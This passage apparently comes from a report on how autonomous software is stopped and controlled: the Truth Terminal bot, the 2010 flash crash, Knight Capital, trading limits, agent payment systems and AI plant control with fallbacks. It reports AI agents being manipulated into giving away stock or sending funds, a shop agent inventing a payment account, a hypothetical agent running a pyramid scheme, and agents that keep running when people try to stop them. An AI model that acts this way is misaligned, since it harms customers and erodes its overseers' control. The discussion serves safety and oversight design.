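On 29 October a hacker took over Ayrey's own X account. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that the hacker was a man in Australia who was "rugging people" (promoting a coin, then selling out and leaving the buyers with something worthless) and who lost the proceeds in online casinos. The hacker did not need to fool a language model, because Ayrey's followers would trust whatever appeared under his name.

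Ayrey said the bot's wallet was "managed by me" and would pass to a legal entity, according to IQ.wiki, a cryptocurrency encyclopedia. In January 2025 he set up a foundation that lets the bot enter into contracts with the help of human custodians. Pirate Wires describes this as a step towards legal personhood. In practice, the foundation replaces one human keeper with several, who would have duties that Ayrey did not have when he managed the wallet alone.

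### Who decided what

There are two serious ways to read the episode. Protos argues that an investor gave money to a human being, and that both men jokingly kept up the fiction of an independent machine. Ayrey's own account puts more weight on the bot. He told Agnew that it had "persuaded me" to act on its behalf, through its humour and the stickiness of its ideas. The main decisions were these:

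| Decision | Who made it | The bot's part |
|---|---|---|
| To put the bot on X | Ayrey | None |
| To send the bitcoin | Andreessen | It posted a list of uses for the money |
| To create GOAT | An anonymous user | It had posted the name about an hour before |
| To ask for an endorsement | Ayrey and traders | It said yes |
| To send tokens to the wallet | Traders | It posted an address |
| To move or sell the holdings | Ayrey | At most, it gave an opinion when he consulted it |
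| To keep the bot running | Ayrey | None |

It is harder to say who was responsible for the posts. Horowitz and Andreessen call the bot autonomous, and Squiffs describes an account that AI controls entirely. Ayrey said that he never wrote the posts and had deleted only two, both of which contained the goatse picture. But he also chose which messages the bot answered and filtered out racism, according to Lazar. He told Agnew that he selected among alternative continuations that the model produced, and he mentioned to Pirate Wires some "stuff that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet". So it seems that the model wrote the posts and Ayrey approved what went out. This gave him a good deal of influence, because someone who picks one draft in ten can give an account almost any personality without writing the posts.

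Protos' reading fits the grant very well, since Andreessen knew that a person would receive the bitcoin, and Ayrey could change the bot's code or shut it down at any time. It fits GOAT less well. Ayrey said that neither he nor the bot had created the coin. Lazar notes that Ayrey had hinted in August at doing something similar, but that does not show he was behind this one. Ayrey did ask the question that produced the first endorsement, and he profited from the answer. But he also built a filter to keep the traders away, which he is unlikely to have done if he was interested only in the money.

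The evidence that the bot's words moved the market is suggestive but weak. GOAT was already trading when the endorsement came, and the "AI millionaire" story soon attracted more buyers, so nobody can say how much of the rise the endorsement caused. The jump in Russell is clearer evidence, but it is a single case, and memecoins often move by 30% for no particular reason. Ayrey's feeling that the bot had persuaded him seems sincere. However, he runs Upward Spiral, a research laboratory founded on the view that ideas spread through people and machines like viruses, and his story suits that view.

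In October, the price of GOAT plummeted when someone took a spelling mistake in one of Truth Terminal's posts as proof that a human was writing them. Lazar notes that language models can make spelling mistakes too, and the price recovered. The buyers evidently cared whether a machine had written the posts, which supports Ayrey's view that the bot mattered. But they also bought because they believed the bot was independent, a mostly false belief that Ayrey and Andreessen had encouraged.

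The two readings are therefore compatible. The model produced text that Ayrey had not planned and found hard to resist, and people made every decision that turned the text into money. Ayrey could have ended the episode on any day that October by closing one program, though by the end of the month this would have put more than $800,000 of his own money at risk.

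## Software that trades and pays

Truth Terminal could not sell any coins without Ayrey, but far simpler programs had been trading on the world's largest exchanges for decades. By 2012, one American firm's order-sending software accounted for about 1% of trading in US shares. Such programs follow fixed rules and contain no language model. Even so, regulators have spent years working out how to stop them when they go wrong, so finance probably has older and better-tested off switches than any AI company.

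### How an order reaches an exchange

Suppose a pension fund's program decides to buy 10,000 shares in a company. It sends an order to a broker, a firm that has permission to trade on the exchange. The broker's software checks the order, may split it into smaller ones, and sends it to the exchange under the broker's own credentials. The exchange's computer matches it with orders to sell. A clearing house, which guarantees both sides of the trade, then completes the swap of money for shares. In the United States, this usually happens on the next working day.

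The fund can switch off its program. The broker can reject the order or stop serving the fund. The exchange can refuse or cancel an order, disconnect the broker, or halt all trading in the share. Once the exchange has matched two orders, however, the trade usually stands. Exchanges sometimes cancel trades made at obviously mistaken prices, but normally a buyer who did not mean to buy has to resell the shares at whatever price the market offers.

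A shopping agent can reach a shop by several routes, and the shop may not recognize it. A trading program, however, has to go through a broker and an exchange, which record who sent each order and are legally required to check it. Orders arrive by the thousand every second, too fast for a person to check, so programs have to check them.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell by nearly 1,000 points before recovering (Los Angeles Times, *$4.1-billion trade set off Wall Street 'flash crash,' report finds*, 2010). Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated together and traced the start of the fall to a mutual fund company that wanted to protect itself against falling share prices.

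According to the regulators' account, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the company started a program at 2:32 pm to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. This spreads out a large sale in a calm market, but in a panic, traders hurriedly pass contracts to one another, which raises the volume and makes the program sell faster.

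The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. High-frequency traders, firms whose software may hold a contract for only seconds, at first bought some of what was being sold, but they and the other middlemen could take on few more contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these middlemen's combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts. By 2:45:28 pm, the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.

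Two weeks later, the chairman of the company that owns the exchange described the last second of the fall to a Senate subcommittee (*Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*, 2010). Many traders had left stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically if the price drops to a certain level. When the price reached 1,062 points, it set off a stop order for 150 contracts. That sale pushed the price down far enough to set off others, including a second order for 150, and the price reached 1,056, where there were more stop orders.

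The exchange's computer was programmed to halt trading for five seconds if a chain of stop orders threatened to move the price by more than six points. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then restarted trading with an auction, as it does at the beginning of each trading day. The first price was 1,056.75, and within three minutes the price had risen to 1,097.

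Duffy, whose company ran the exchange, credited the pause with the recovery. The stock market had no effective pause, and its behaviour supports him. The halts that covered all US shares were not triggered, because the Dow had fallen by just under 10% and the threshold at that time of day was 20%. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares, but orders then went to other exchanges that had no such rule. More than two minutes after the E-mini had begun to recover, shares in Accenture, a large consulting firm, traded at one cent. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

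The pause in E-mini trading may not have caused the recovery. A fund that tracks the same index turned upward at about the same moment without a pause of its own. But traders keep the two prices close together, so the pause may have helped both, and one afternoon is not enough evidence to settle the question. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short if important news had caused a fall.

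The pause also worked without anyone identifying the cause, because the exchange's rule depended only on the price. The mutual fund's program kept selling until 2:51 pm, while the market was rising, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Five years after the crash, US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to it by placing orders he did not intend to fill, and he pleaded guilty in 2016.

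### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US shares. In late July 2012 it began installing new software on the eight servers that split up customers' orders and sent them to exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg.

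Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code without testing whether the old function still worked. When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders carrying the reused signal reached the eighth server, which began sending orders to the exchanges and did not stop. From 212 customer orders it produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 19,000 for each order.

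After 45 minutes, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion worth of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion worth it did not own. It lost over $460 million on these positions, an average of about $10.2 million a minute. The final loss also depended on the prices Knight got when it closed the positions.

From about 8:01 am, an hour and a half before the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts, but the monitoring program did not display the account's limit and its figures lagged behind the trading.

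Knight's engineers then looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly. This activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Stop time is the time from the start of unwanted behaviour to its end, and it consists of detection, decision and execution. Knight's staff noticed the strange position around the opening, so they spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do. They had no instructions for such an incident, and the SEC concluded that they had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

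The account where the position built up had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions totalled $6.65 billion, so they grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. An automatic limit would have stopped the server within about a second, with a trivial loss. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of another trading group's strategies.

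### Controls outside the trading program

The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, already required most of what Knight lacked. A broker must have automated checks that block orders above preset credit or capital limits and orders that look mistaken or duplicated. The broker must control these checks itself, not leave them to the customer whose program is trading. Its chief executive must certify every year that the checks comply with the rule.

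Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and decided that they satisfied the rule. It had mostly confirmed that the existing controls worked, and had not considered what would happen if the order-sending software malfunctioned. Nine months before the disaster, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used test data to quote real prices, and it had fixed only that problem. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, equal to about 70 seconds of losses at the average rate on 1 August. The SEC (2013) announced that this was the first enforcement action under the rule.

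European Union rules that took effect in January 2018 require firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", which lets them immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders on every exchange. Exchanges must also be able to cancel a firm's orders, for example when its system is producing erroneous duplicates. A firm must be able to tell which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order, so that it can shut down one program without stopping the rest of its trading. Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades, so Knight's would have remained on its books.

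Exchanges have also extended their circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large price movement. In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute halt across all US markets for any stock covered by the rule whose price moved by 10% within five minutes, according to CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). This prevented orders from escaping to other exchanges, as they had in May. Moving price bands replaced the rule in 2013. Separate halts now stop trading across the whole stock market when the S&P 500 falls by 7%, 13% or 20% in a day. The 7% halt was triggered four times in March 2020.

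Limits and circuit breakers work automatically, but someone usually has to decide to use a kill function. Knight could presumably have cut its connection to the exchanges at any point during those 45 minutes, but a kill function is of little use when staff don't know whether to use it. All these controls apply to an order whether it comes from a person, a simple program or a language model, so an AI agent that trades shares through a regulated broker is already subject to them.

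### Language models with money to spend

In October 2025 a research company called Nof1 gave six leading language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives in a contest called Alpha Arena. Software sent each model market data, the model replied with trades, and nobody had to approve them. After a little over two weeks, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max had gained about 22% and a DeepSeek model about 5%, while the models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI had lost between 31% and 63%. The combined value of the six accounts fell from $60,000 to about $43,000. In a second contest, which used US shares and ended that December, most of the entrants again lost money.

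The rankings mean little, because the results of two weeks of trading with borrowed money depend mostly on luck, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger than those that competed. The contests did show that a language model can trade unsupervised with very little supporting software. The models had no access to money beyond their stakes, which was a simple and effective safeguard.

Running a shop takes more than trading does, because it also involves talking with customers. In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by chat, while Andon Labs staff filled the shelves and secretly acted as its wholesaler. It started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. It turned down $100 for a pack of soft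 drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and let customers talk it into discounts. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

Later in 2025, Anthropic used newer models, gave them better records of what each item had cost, and required them to check prices and delivery times before making offers. The shop then mostly made money. But when *The Wall Street Journal* installed a similar machine in its newsroom, reporters persuaded it to give its stock away, partly with forged documents from an imaginary board of directors, and it lost more than $1,000. The customers probably made as much difference as the model, since the reporters were trying hard to break the machine. In 2026 Andon Labs put an agent called Luna in charge of a real shop in San Francisco, staffed by people the agent had interviewed.

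Other agents controlled more money. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* describes an OpenClaw agent named Lobstar Wilde that tried to tip somebody about $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker got another agent, AIxbt, to send $100,000 worth of the cryptocurrency ether. Knight's $2 million limit failed because nothing enforced it, and these agents apparently had no effective limit either. A cap of $1,000 per payment would have prevented nearly all of both losses without making either agent more capable.

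### Payment systems built for agents

An agent can pay with whatever its user gives it, including a saved credit card. However, the shop cannot see what the user allowed the agent to do, and the agent can spend up to the card's limit. Since 2025, payment companies have built systems for agents.

Visa and Mastercard both announced products in April 2025 that let AI agents pay by card. The agent receives a token, a substitute for the card number that works only for that agent and within limits the user has accepted. The bank can cancel the token without replacing the card. The payment goes through the usual card network, so the customer can still dispute it.

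The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced with a group of payment companies in September 2025, provides proof that a user has authorised an agent's purchase. The user signs a "mandate", a digital record of what the agent may buy. If the user is present, the mandate can cover specific goods at a specific price. Otherwise, it sets conditions the agent must meet. In the earlier example of a train ticket to London, the user's £60 limit existed only in the instructions to the agent. A mandate could put that limit in a form that the rail company and the card issuer can check. It would not help if instructions on a hostile web page led the agent to buy the wrong ticket for £59.

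x402, a payment standard that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched in May 2025, is designed for very small payments. The designers of the web reserved an error code, 402, for pages that require payment, but hardly anyone used it. A payment under x402 goes roughly like this:

1. The agent's software requests a page or a piece of data.
2. The website replies with code 402, a price and an address to pay.
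3. The software signs a payment from the agent's wallet and repeats the request with the payment attached.
4. The website, or a service acting for it, checks and completes the payment, then sends the data.

Software can pay without an account, card or password. Xu (2026) points out in *The Agent Economy* that card processors typically charge at least 30 cents per transaction, which rules out using a card to pay a tenth of a cent for one answer from a model, because the fee would be 300 times the price.

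Small payments on the web have failed before, partly because of fees. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure mainly to the effort of deciding whether each page is worth a few cents. An agent removes this obstacle, because the user can set a policy once and let the software apply it thousands of times. Since nobody will approve thousands of payments one by one, the policy replaces human review of each payment, and its quality matters a great deal.

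### Who can freeze or reverse a payment

Money in a bank account is an entry in the bank's records, and the bank can refuse to change it. Cryptocurrency payments are recorded on a blockchain, a shared record with no central keeper. Many computers hold copies of it and accept any payment with a valid signature from the wallet's keys. Most x402 payments use stablecoins, which a company issues and aims to keep worth a dollar each. The company can usually block particular addresses, which gives it some of a bank's control.

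| | Bank or card payment | Bitcoin from a self-held wallet | Company-issued stablecoin from a self-held wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse it | The bank or card network | In practice, nobody | The issuer, if it has blocked the address |
| Who can freeze the remaining money | The bank, sometimes on a court's or government's order | Nobody | The issuer |
| Who can reverse it | Often the bank or card issuer | Only the recipient, by sending the money back | Only the recipient, though the issuer can freeze the coins where they arrive |
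| Who knows the payer's identity | The bank | Perhaps an exchange, if the payer has used one that checks identities | The same, and the issuer if the payer bought coins from it directly |

If an exchange holds a user's keys, it can freeze the coins much as a bank would freeze an account, but only while the coins remain there. People usually need an exchange or a similar service to turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money, so governments concentrate their rules on these services.

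A bank may be unable to recover a transfer if the recipient has already emptied the account, and a blockchain payment can occasionally be undone. In 2016, most users of the Ethereum blockchain agreed to rewrite its record to reverse a large theft, but they did so only once, after weeks of argument. Card companies handle disputed payments every day, so an agent that pays the wrong person is much more likely to get the money back if it paid by card.

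Allen and colleagues note that Circle and Tether, the main stablecoin issuers, can and do freeze coins. These companies can therefore stop the most common kind of agent payment in cryptocurrency. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* concedes this but argues that criminals still launder a great deal of money through stablecoins, and that an agent could choose a coin or an exchange with weaker controls.

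### Whether a wallet makes an agent independent

Xu wants agents to have wallets so that they can operate without depending on people. Xu argues that every agent is currently a tool because it relies on a person who holds the bank account, the legal identity or the keys. Any person or program can generate a pair of cryptographic keys without permission. An agent with its own keys could own things, build a reputation and make agreements through smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that pay out automatically when certain conditions are met.

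*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* describes the technology in largely the same way and presents it as a cause for alarm. It points out that society controls harmful payments mainly through banks, whereas nobody can disable a self-held wallet on the blockchain itself or, in most cases, delete a smart contract. Addresses don't identify their owners, so investigators may not know which agent made a payment, or whether an agent made it at all. In the paper's hypothetical example, an operator tells an agent to increase its holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Even if someone finds the agent and shuts it down, the contract can keep taking victims' money.

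In a survey that first appeared in June 2026, Allen and colleagues argue that a wallet does not make an agent autonomous. They think the word confuses an agent's ability to choose its own actions with an ability to keep running when people try to stop it. Many agents can already choose their own actions, but whoever administers their servers can still turn those servers off. A wallet provides neither ability and only lets an agent make payments without a person approving each one, which software connected to an ordinary bank can also do.

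The survey responds more to companies that sell wallets for agents than to the paper about harm, which Ari Juels, one of the survey's editors, wrote with Bill Marino. The survey and the paper disagree less than they seem to. The survey is right about agents that run on a known operator's servers, as nearly all agents have so far. Truth Terminal, for example, had a wallet, but Ayrey could still have shut the program down.

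But the off switch helps only if somebody who controls the servers notices the problem and wants to stop it. It may not help a victim who has only a blockchain address and does not know who runs the servers. Turning off the servers also does not recover money the agent has already sent or remove the contracts it has left behind. On these points the warning still holds despite the survey's objection, and according to the survey itself, no operator in a decentralised system can suspend an agent or reverse a fraudulent payment.

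The survey also treats "unstoppable autonomous agents" as an open research problem. Such an agent would run on computers that no single party controls, and might pay for its own computing. Its wallet would then matter much more, because cutting off its money might be one of the few ways left to stop it. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how soon agents will be able to run without a cooperative operator, which depends on far more than payments.

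Both papers recommend similar precautions. Allen and colleagues suggest caps on spending, limits on the rate of transactions, and a mechanism that suspends an agent's permissions when its spending suddenly speeds up, like a stock market's circuit breaker. Marino and Juels add wallets that need a second signature from a person, and smart contracts with a built-in kill switch. Someone has to install these safeguards before the agent starts making payments, because there may be no bank to ask for help afterwards.

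## AI in the control of factories and power systems

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves, turbines and production lines. Most of this equipment follows fixed rules that engineers wrote and tested, but since the mid-2010s companies have given some of the work to AI systems that learn from data. Unlike a trading halt, which leaves shares with their owners, stopping the software in a chemical plant does not stop the liquids from flowing and reacting.

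### How a plant is controlled

Suppose a tank should hold 2 metres of water. A sensor measures the level and sends the measurement to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, sturdy computer near the equipment. The PLC compares the measurement with the target, or setpoint, and adjusts the inlet valve. It repeats this cycle, often many times a second.

Most such controllers use a formula called PID, for "proportional, integral, derivative":

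valve opening = K₁ × error + K₂ × (error added up over time) + K₃ × (rate of change of error)

The error is the setpoint minus the measurement, and engineers choose the three constants. If the level is 1.9 metres and K₁ is 50 percentage points per metre, the first term opens the valve by 5 percentage points. If a leak keeps the level slightly low, the second term grows until the valve lets in enough water to offset the leak. The third term reacts to how fast the level is changing, which helps prevent overshooting. Engineers can usually work out in advance how such a controller will behave, which is much harder with a neural network.

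Operators supervise the controllers from screens in a control room. They can change a setpoint, respond to an alarm or take over a valve by hand. Many large plants also have advanced process control, software that uses a mathematical model of the plant to coordinate several controllers.

A separate safety system has its own sensors and controller, and often its own valves. If the pressure passes a fixed limit, for example, it forces the equipment into a safe state by cutting off the fuel or opening a vent. It acts without anyone's approval and, like the pause in E-mini trading in 2010, without identifying the cause. Engineers keep it apart from the ordinary controls so that a fault in those controls, or in an AI system that directs them, cannot disable it. The separation can fail, as it did in 2017 when intruders used malware known as Triton to get into the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical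 plant. They were discovered after the controllers shut down part of the plant.

### Advice, targets and closed-loop control

AI can take part in this arrangement in three ways, which differ in what happens when the AI stops:

| Role of the AI | Where its output goes | What moves the equipment | If the AI stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | To an operator's screen | The operator, if convinced | The operator carries on without it |
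| Setting targets | To ordinary controllers, within limits that engineers have fixed | The ordinary controllers | The controllers keep working towards the last target |
| Closed-loop control | To valves, motors or magnets | The AI's own commands | Something else must take over, sometimes at once |

In closed-loop control, software reads the sensors and adjusts the equipment without a person approving each change. Ordinary PID controllers already do this, so the only new part is using a learned model.

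### Google's data-centre cooling

In 2016 Google and DeepMind, its AI laboratory, built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Operators checked the recommendations and carried them out, and learned some better practices this way, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators found the work took too much effort and asked whether the system could save as much energy without their involvement.

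The 2018 version therefore acted directly. Every five minutes, software in the cloud collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature, and the software picked the one predicted to use the least energy while staying within the safety limits. It sent these actions to the data centre, where the local control system checked them and carried them out.

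Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms:

- The software estimates how confident it is in each possible action and discards the doubtful ones.
- It checks the chosen actions against limits set by the operators, and the local control system checks them again against its own.
- The cloud software and the data centre stay in constant communication.
- Monitoring runs continuously to catch any breach of the limits.
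- After a breach, the system switches automatically to a neutral state.
- Switching is gradual, so that the equipment does not get a sudden change of instructions.
- Conventional rules remain available as a backup.
- A human command always takes priority over the AI's.

Operators could turn off AI control at any time, and the site would return to its conventional rules. Google also limited the system to a narrower range of conditions than it might have used, which sacrificed some of the savings. This probably also improved safety by keeping the equipment in conditions that the conventional rules could handle if the site had to switch back to them.

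Energy savings per unit of cooling grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months. These are Google's own figures, and they compare the system with the data centres' past performance, so some of the gain could have had other causes. Google did not publish how often the system breached a limit or an operator took over, which would be better evidence about the safeguards.

DeepMind later tried a similar method in two commercial buildings with the cooling company Trane, and in 2022 reported energy savings of about 9% and 13%. Gao left to co-found Phaidra, which sells AI control for industrial cooling.

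### Plasma in the TCV fusion device

The TCV tokamak, a research machine in Lausanne, Switzerland, uses magnetic fields to hold plasma away from the walls of its ring-shaped chamber. Plasma is a gas so hot that electrons have separated from its atoms. The plasma is unstable and would hit the walls almost immediately if the magnets did not keep correcting its position.

In February 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that a single neural network had controlled all 19 of the coils that shape and position the plasma. It read 92 measurements and set the coils' voltages 10,000 times a second. The researchers had trained it in a simulator by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score), and it did not keep learning on the real machine. A conventional controller started each plasma and handed control to the network at a set moment. The network then held the plasma in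 several shapes, and in one experiment it kept two plasmas in the chamber for a fifth of a second.

No person could have taken part in this closed-loop control, because someone who takes a fifth of a second to react would be about 2,000 decisions late. People could control the system only beforehand, through the simulator, the training score and the limits on the equipment, or afterwards, by deciding whether to run the network again. That was acceptable at TCV because an experiment lasts a few seconds at most and the machine can withstand losing its plasma. A power-producing tokamak would hold far more energy, and a sudden loss of control could damage it.

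In 2023 the same groups reported considerably more accurate control of the plasma's shape and shorter training times. In 2024 a team led from Princeton described a neural network at DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego, that predicted a type of instability about 300 milliseconds ahead and adjusted the machine to avoid it. In October 2025 DeepMind announced that it would work with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. All of these are experiments, so they provide little evidence about how AI plasma control would perform over years of unattended operation.

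### A distillation column under AI control for 35 days

The third case is a distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture by boiling it, at a working chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant belonged to JSR, whose business there later became ENEOS Materials. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. At that rate, they would make more than 3,000 rounds of adjustments in 35 days.

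Yokogawa (2022), the automation company that supplied the AI, said in its announcement that PID controllers and advanced process control had not been able to do this job. The results depended on the operator's skill, and small inconsistencies caused brief upsets. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that the plant's owner wanted the column to run entirely under AI control for at least 30 days, making good product and using mainly recovered heat.

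The engineers built a simulator from real plant data, trained the controller in it by reinforcement learning, and then tested the controller in phases. The controller ran the column from 17 January to 21 February 2022, which the companies called a world first. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the owner had formally adopted the controller after almost a year of testing. The companies said it used about 40% less steam than manual control. A later Yokogawa article, *"A world's first" is now routine*, describes its use as ordinary practice.

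Almost a year of operation is much better evidence than 35 days, because a column behaves differently in summer and winter. But the evidence still covers only one column, and every account of it comes from the companies or relies on them. The controller adjusted only two valves, and the plant kept its other controls and its operators, who had been doing the same work by hand and could presumably do it again.

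In May 2022 Yokogawa and the mobile operator Docomo announced a successful test in which the same algorithm controlled equipment remotely, through the cloud and a 5G connection (Yokogawa, 2022). An operator can stop a remote AI controller by cutting the connection, but a network fault can also stop it, so the equipment has to cope with losing its controller.

### Newer deployments, and models that write controller code

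The best-documented recent deployment also uses Yokogawa's algorithm. In 2025 Yokogawa and the oil company Saudi Aramco announced that several AI agents were jointly controlling the removal of acidic gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant. They reported cutting the use of steam and chemical absorbent by 10% to 15%, and electricity by about 5%. As at Yokkaichi, the figures come from the supplier and its customer.

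The evidence is thinner elsewhere. Robert Lee, the head of the OT security company Dragos, writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026) that early adopters are deploying AI applications and controllers, and that some companies are exploring AI agents for battery, solar and wind farms and for mining. He doesn't name any of them or give numbers.

Language models have mostly been used in factories to write the programs that PLCs run. Siemens, one of the largest makers of PLCs, sells an assistant that turns an engineer's description into controller code. The German engineering firm thyssenkrupp Automation Engineering planned to use it worldwide from 2025. The engineer reviews the code, tests it and loads it onto the controller.

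Errors in such code can move machinery, so researchers have tried to check it automatically. In 2024 Mohamad Fakih and colleagues described LLM4PLC, a system in which a language model writes a program, a compiler checks whether it is valid, and a verification tool checks whether it meets a formal specification. The errors go back to the model, which tries again. This raised the success rate from 47% to 72%. Models have improved a great deal since then, but however good the model, the verification tool can only confirm that a program meets its specification, which may omit a dangerous case.

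The language model has no part in running the plant once the code is on the controller. If the model were turned off, the code would keep running, just as a smart contract stays in place after the trading agent that launched it is shut down. The plant's protection therefore depends on whoever reviews the code before loading it, and on the separate safety system afterwards.

### Why "off" is not always safe

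Many machines are safe when switched off. A conveyor belt or robot arm that loses power stops, usually without causing harm. Other equipment is safe only while some part of it keeps running. A chemical reactor whose contents give off heat can overheat if the cooling pump stops. Immediately after a nuclear reactor shuts down, its fuel still produces 6% or 7% of its full heat, which is about 200 megawatts for a large reactor. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but three of them melted down because the tsunami later disabled their cooling.

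On a power grid, an action that protects one power station can also endanger the rest. Supply has to match demand from moment to moment, and voltage has to stay within limits. On 28 April 2025, rising voltage in Spain caused generators to disconnect to protect themselves. Each disconnection made conditions worse for the generators still connected, and within seconds almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal had lost power. AI did not cause this blackout, but switching off an AI system that ran thousands of batteries could have a similar effect if the batteries were supplying the grid and all stopped at once.

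Engineers therefore separate turning off the AI from turning off the plant. When the AI stops, a simpler fallback controller takes over and either keeps the equipment running or shuts it down in an orderly way. The fallback usually needs a timer to detect failures. The AI sends a signal at regular intervals, and the fallback takes control if the signal is late or the AI's command is outside the permitted range.

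Switching control from the AI to the fallback can cause a sudden change in the plant. Suppose the AI is holding a cooling valve 62% open, but the fallback would have started at 40%. An immediate switch would sharply reduce the cooling. To prevent this, the fallback tracks the valve's actual position while the AI is in control, starts from 62%, and adjusts gradually. Google's "smooth transfer" has the same purpose.

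A fallback can only keep the plant safe in conditions that its designers planned for. If the AI has found an efficient way to run the plant that the older controller has never handled, switching to that controller may cause a disruption. The fallback also has to be kept up to date as the equipment changes, even though it may go unused for months. People can take over instead only if enough of them still know how to run the plant by hand. For a plasma like the one in the TCV tokamak, the replacement would have to act within milliseconds.

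### An agent that reboots equipment during an attack

Software could also decide when to interrupt a plant's operations. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained a small reinforcement-learning agent, not a language model, to respond when an intruder gets into a plant's network. They tested it on a software copy of a network with three supervisory computers, two programmable logic controllers and two water tanks.

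The agent cannot see the intruder, but every 30 seconds it receives six counts of the data packets crossing parts of the network and uses them to estimate how far the intruder has got. It can then do nothing, or reset one of the supervisory computers, one of the tank processes, or everything. A reset reboots the target and changes its password and network address, which shuts the intruder out but may interrupt production.

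Le and Stadler modelled this choice by assigning penalty points to intrusions and resets. A tank that the intruder has tampered with adds 10 points in every 30-second period. A supervisory computer adds 1.5 points if the intruder has got into it, and 3.5 if the intruder has also learned to control the tanks from it. Resetting a computer adds 2 points and resetting a tank process adds 3, so resetting everything adds 12. The agent learns to minimise the expected total.

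Resetting a tank loses 3 points and saves 10 if someone has tampered with it, so looking only one period ahead, a reset is worthwhile when the chance of tampering is above 30%. The agent may therefore reset a process that is probably working normally. That is reasonable for these tanks, since tampering continues until somebody fixes it and a reset loses few points. But if interrupting a process lost 30 points, as it might for a furnace or a chemical reactor, the same one-period reasoning would never justify a reset.

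The training data took 14 days to collect and covered 40,000 periods, although a full model of the traffic would have needed about 100 million. The best version of the agent still performed nearly as well against three kinds of attacker as an agent that could see everything the intruder did. Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, points out that the agent's estimates rely on a model of how the attacker behaves, which a real intruder may not follow.

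Le and Stadler have not yet accounted for operational safety, but plan to do so in tests on industrial equipment. Until then, the agent's penalties account for disruption but not for the risk of a reset hurting someone. In a real plant, the engineers who know what happens when each machine stops would have to set those penalties, and would probably forbid some resets.

### Official guidance and the gap in monitoring

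The main official advice on the subject is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which is voluntary. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it on 3 December 2025 with eight other agencies from the United States and six other countries.

CISA and its partners sort a plant's computers into levels, from sensors and valves at level 0, through controllers, operator screens and site-wide systems, to the company's business network at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they might use data exported from the plant. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they can make up plausible but false information.

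The agencies advise plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve each action. They warn that when AI directly influences the controls, a problem can grow before the operators notice it. They also recommend that plants:

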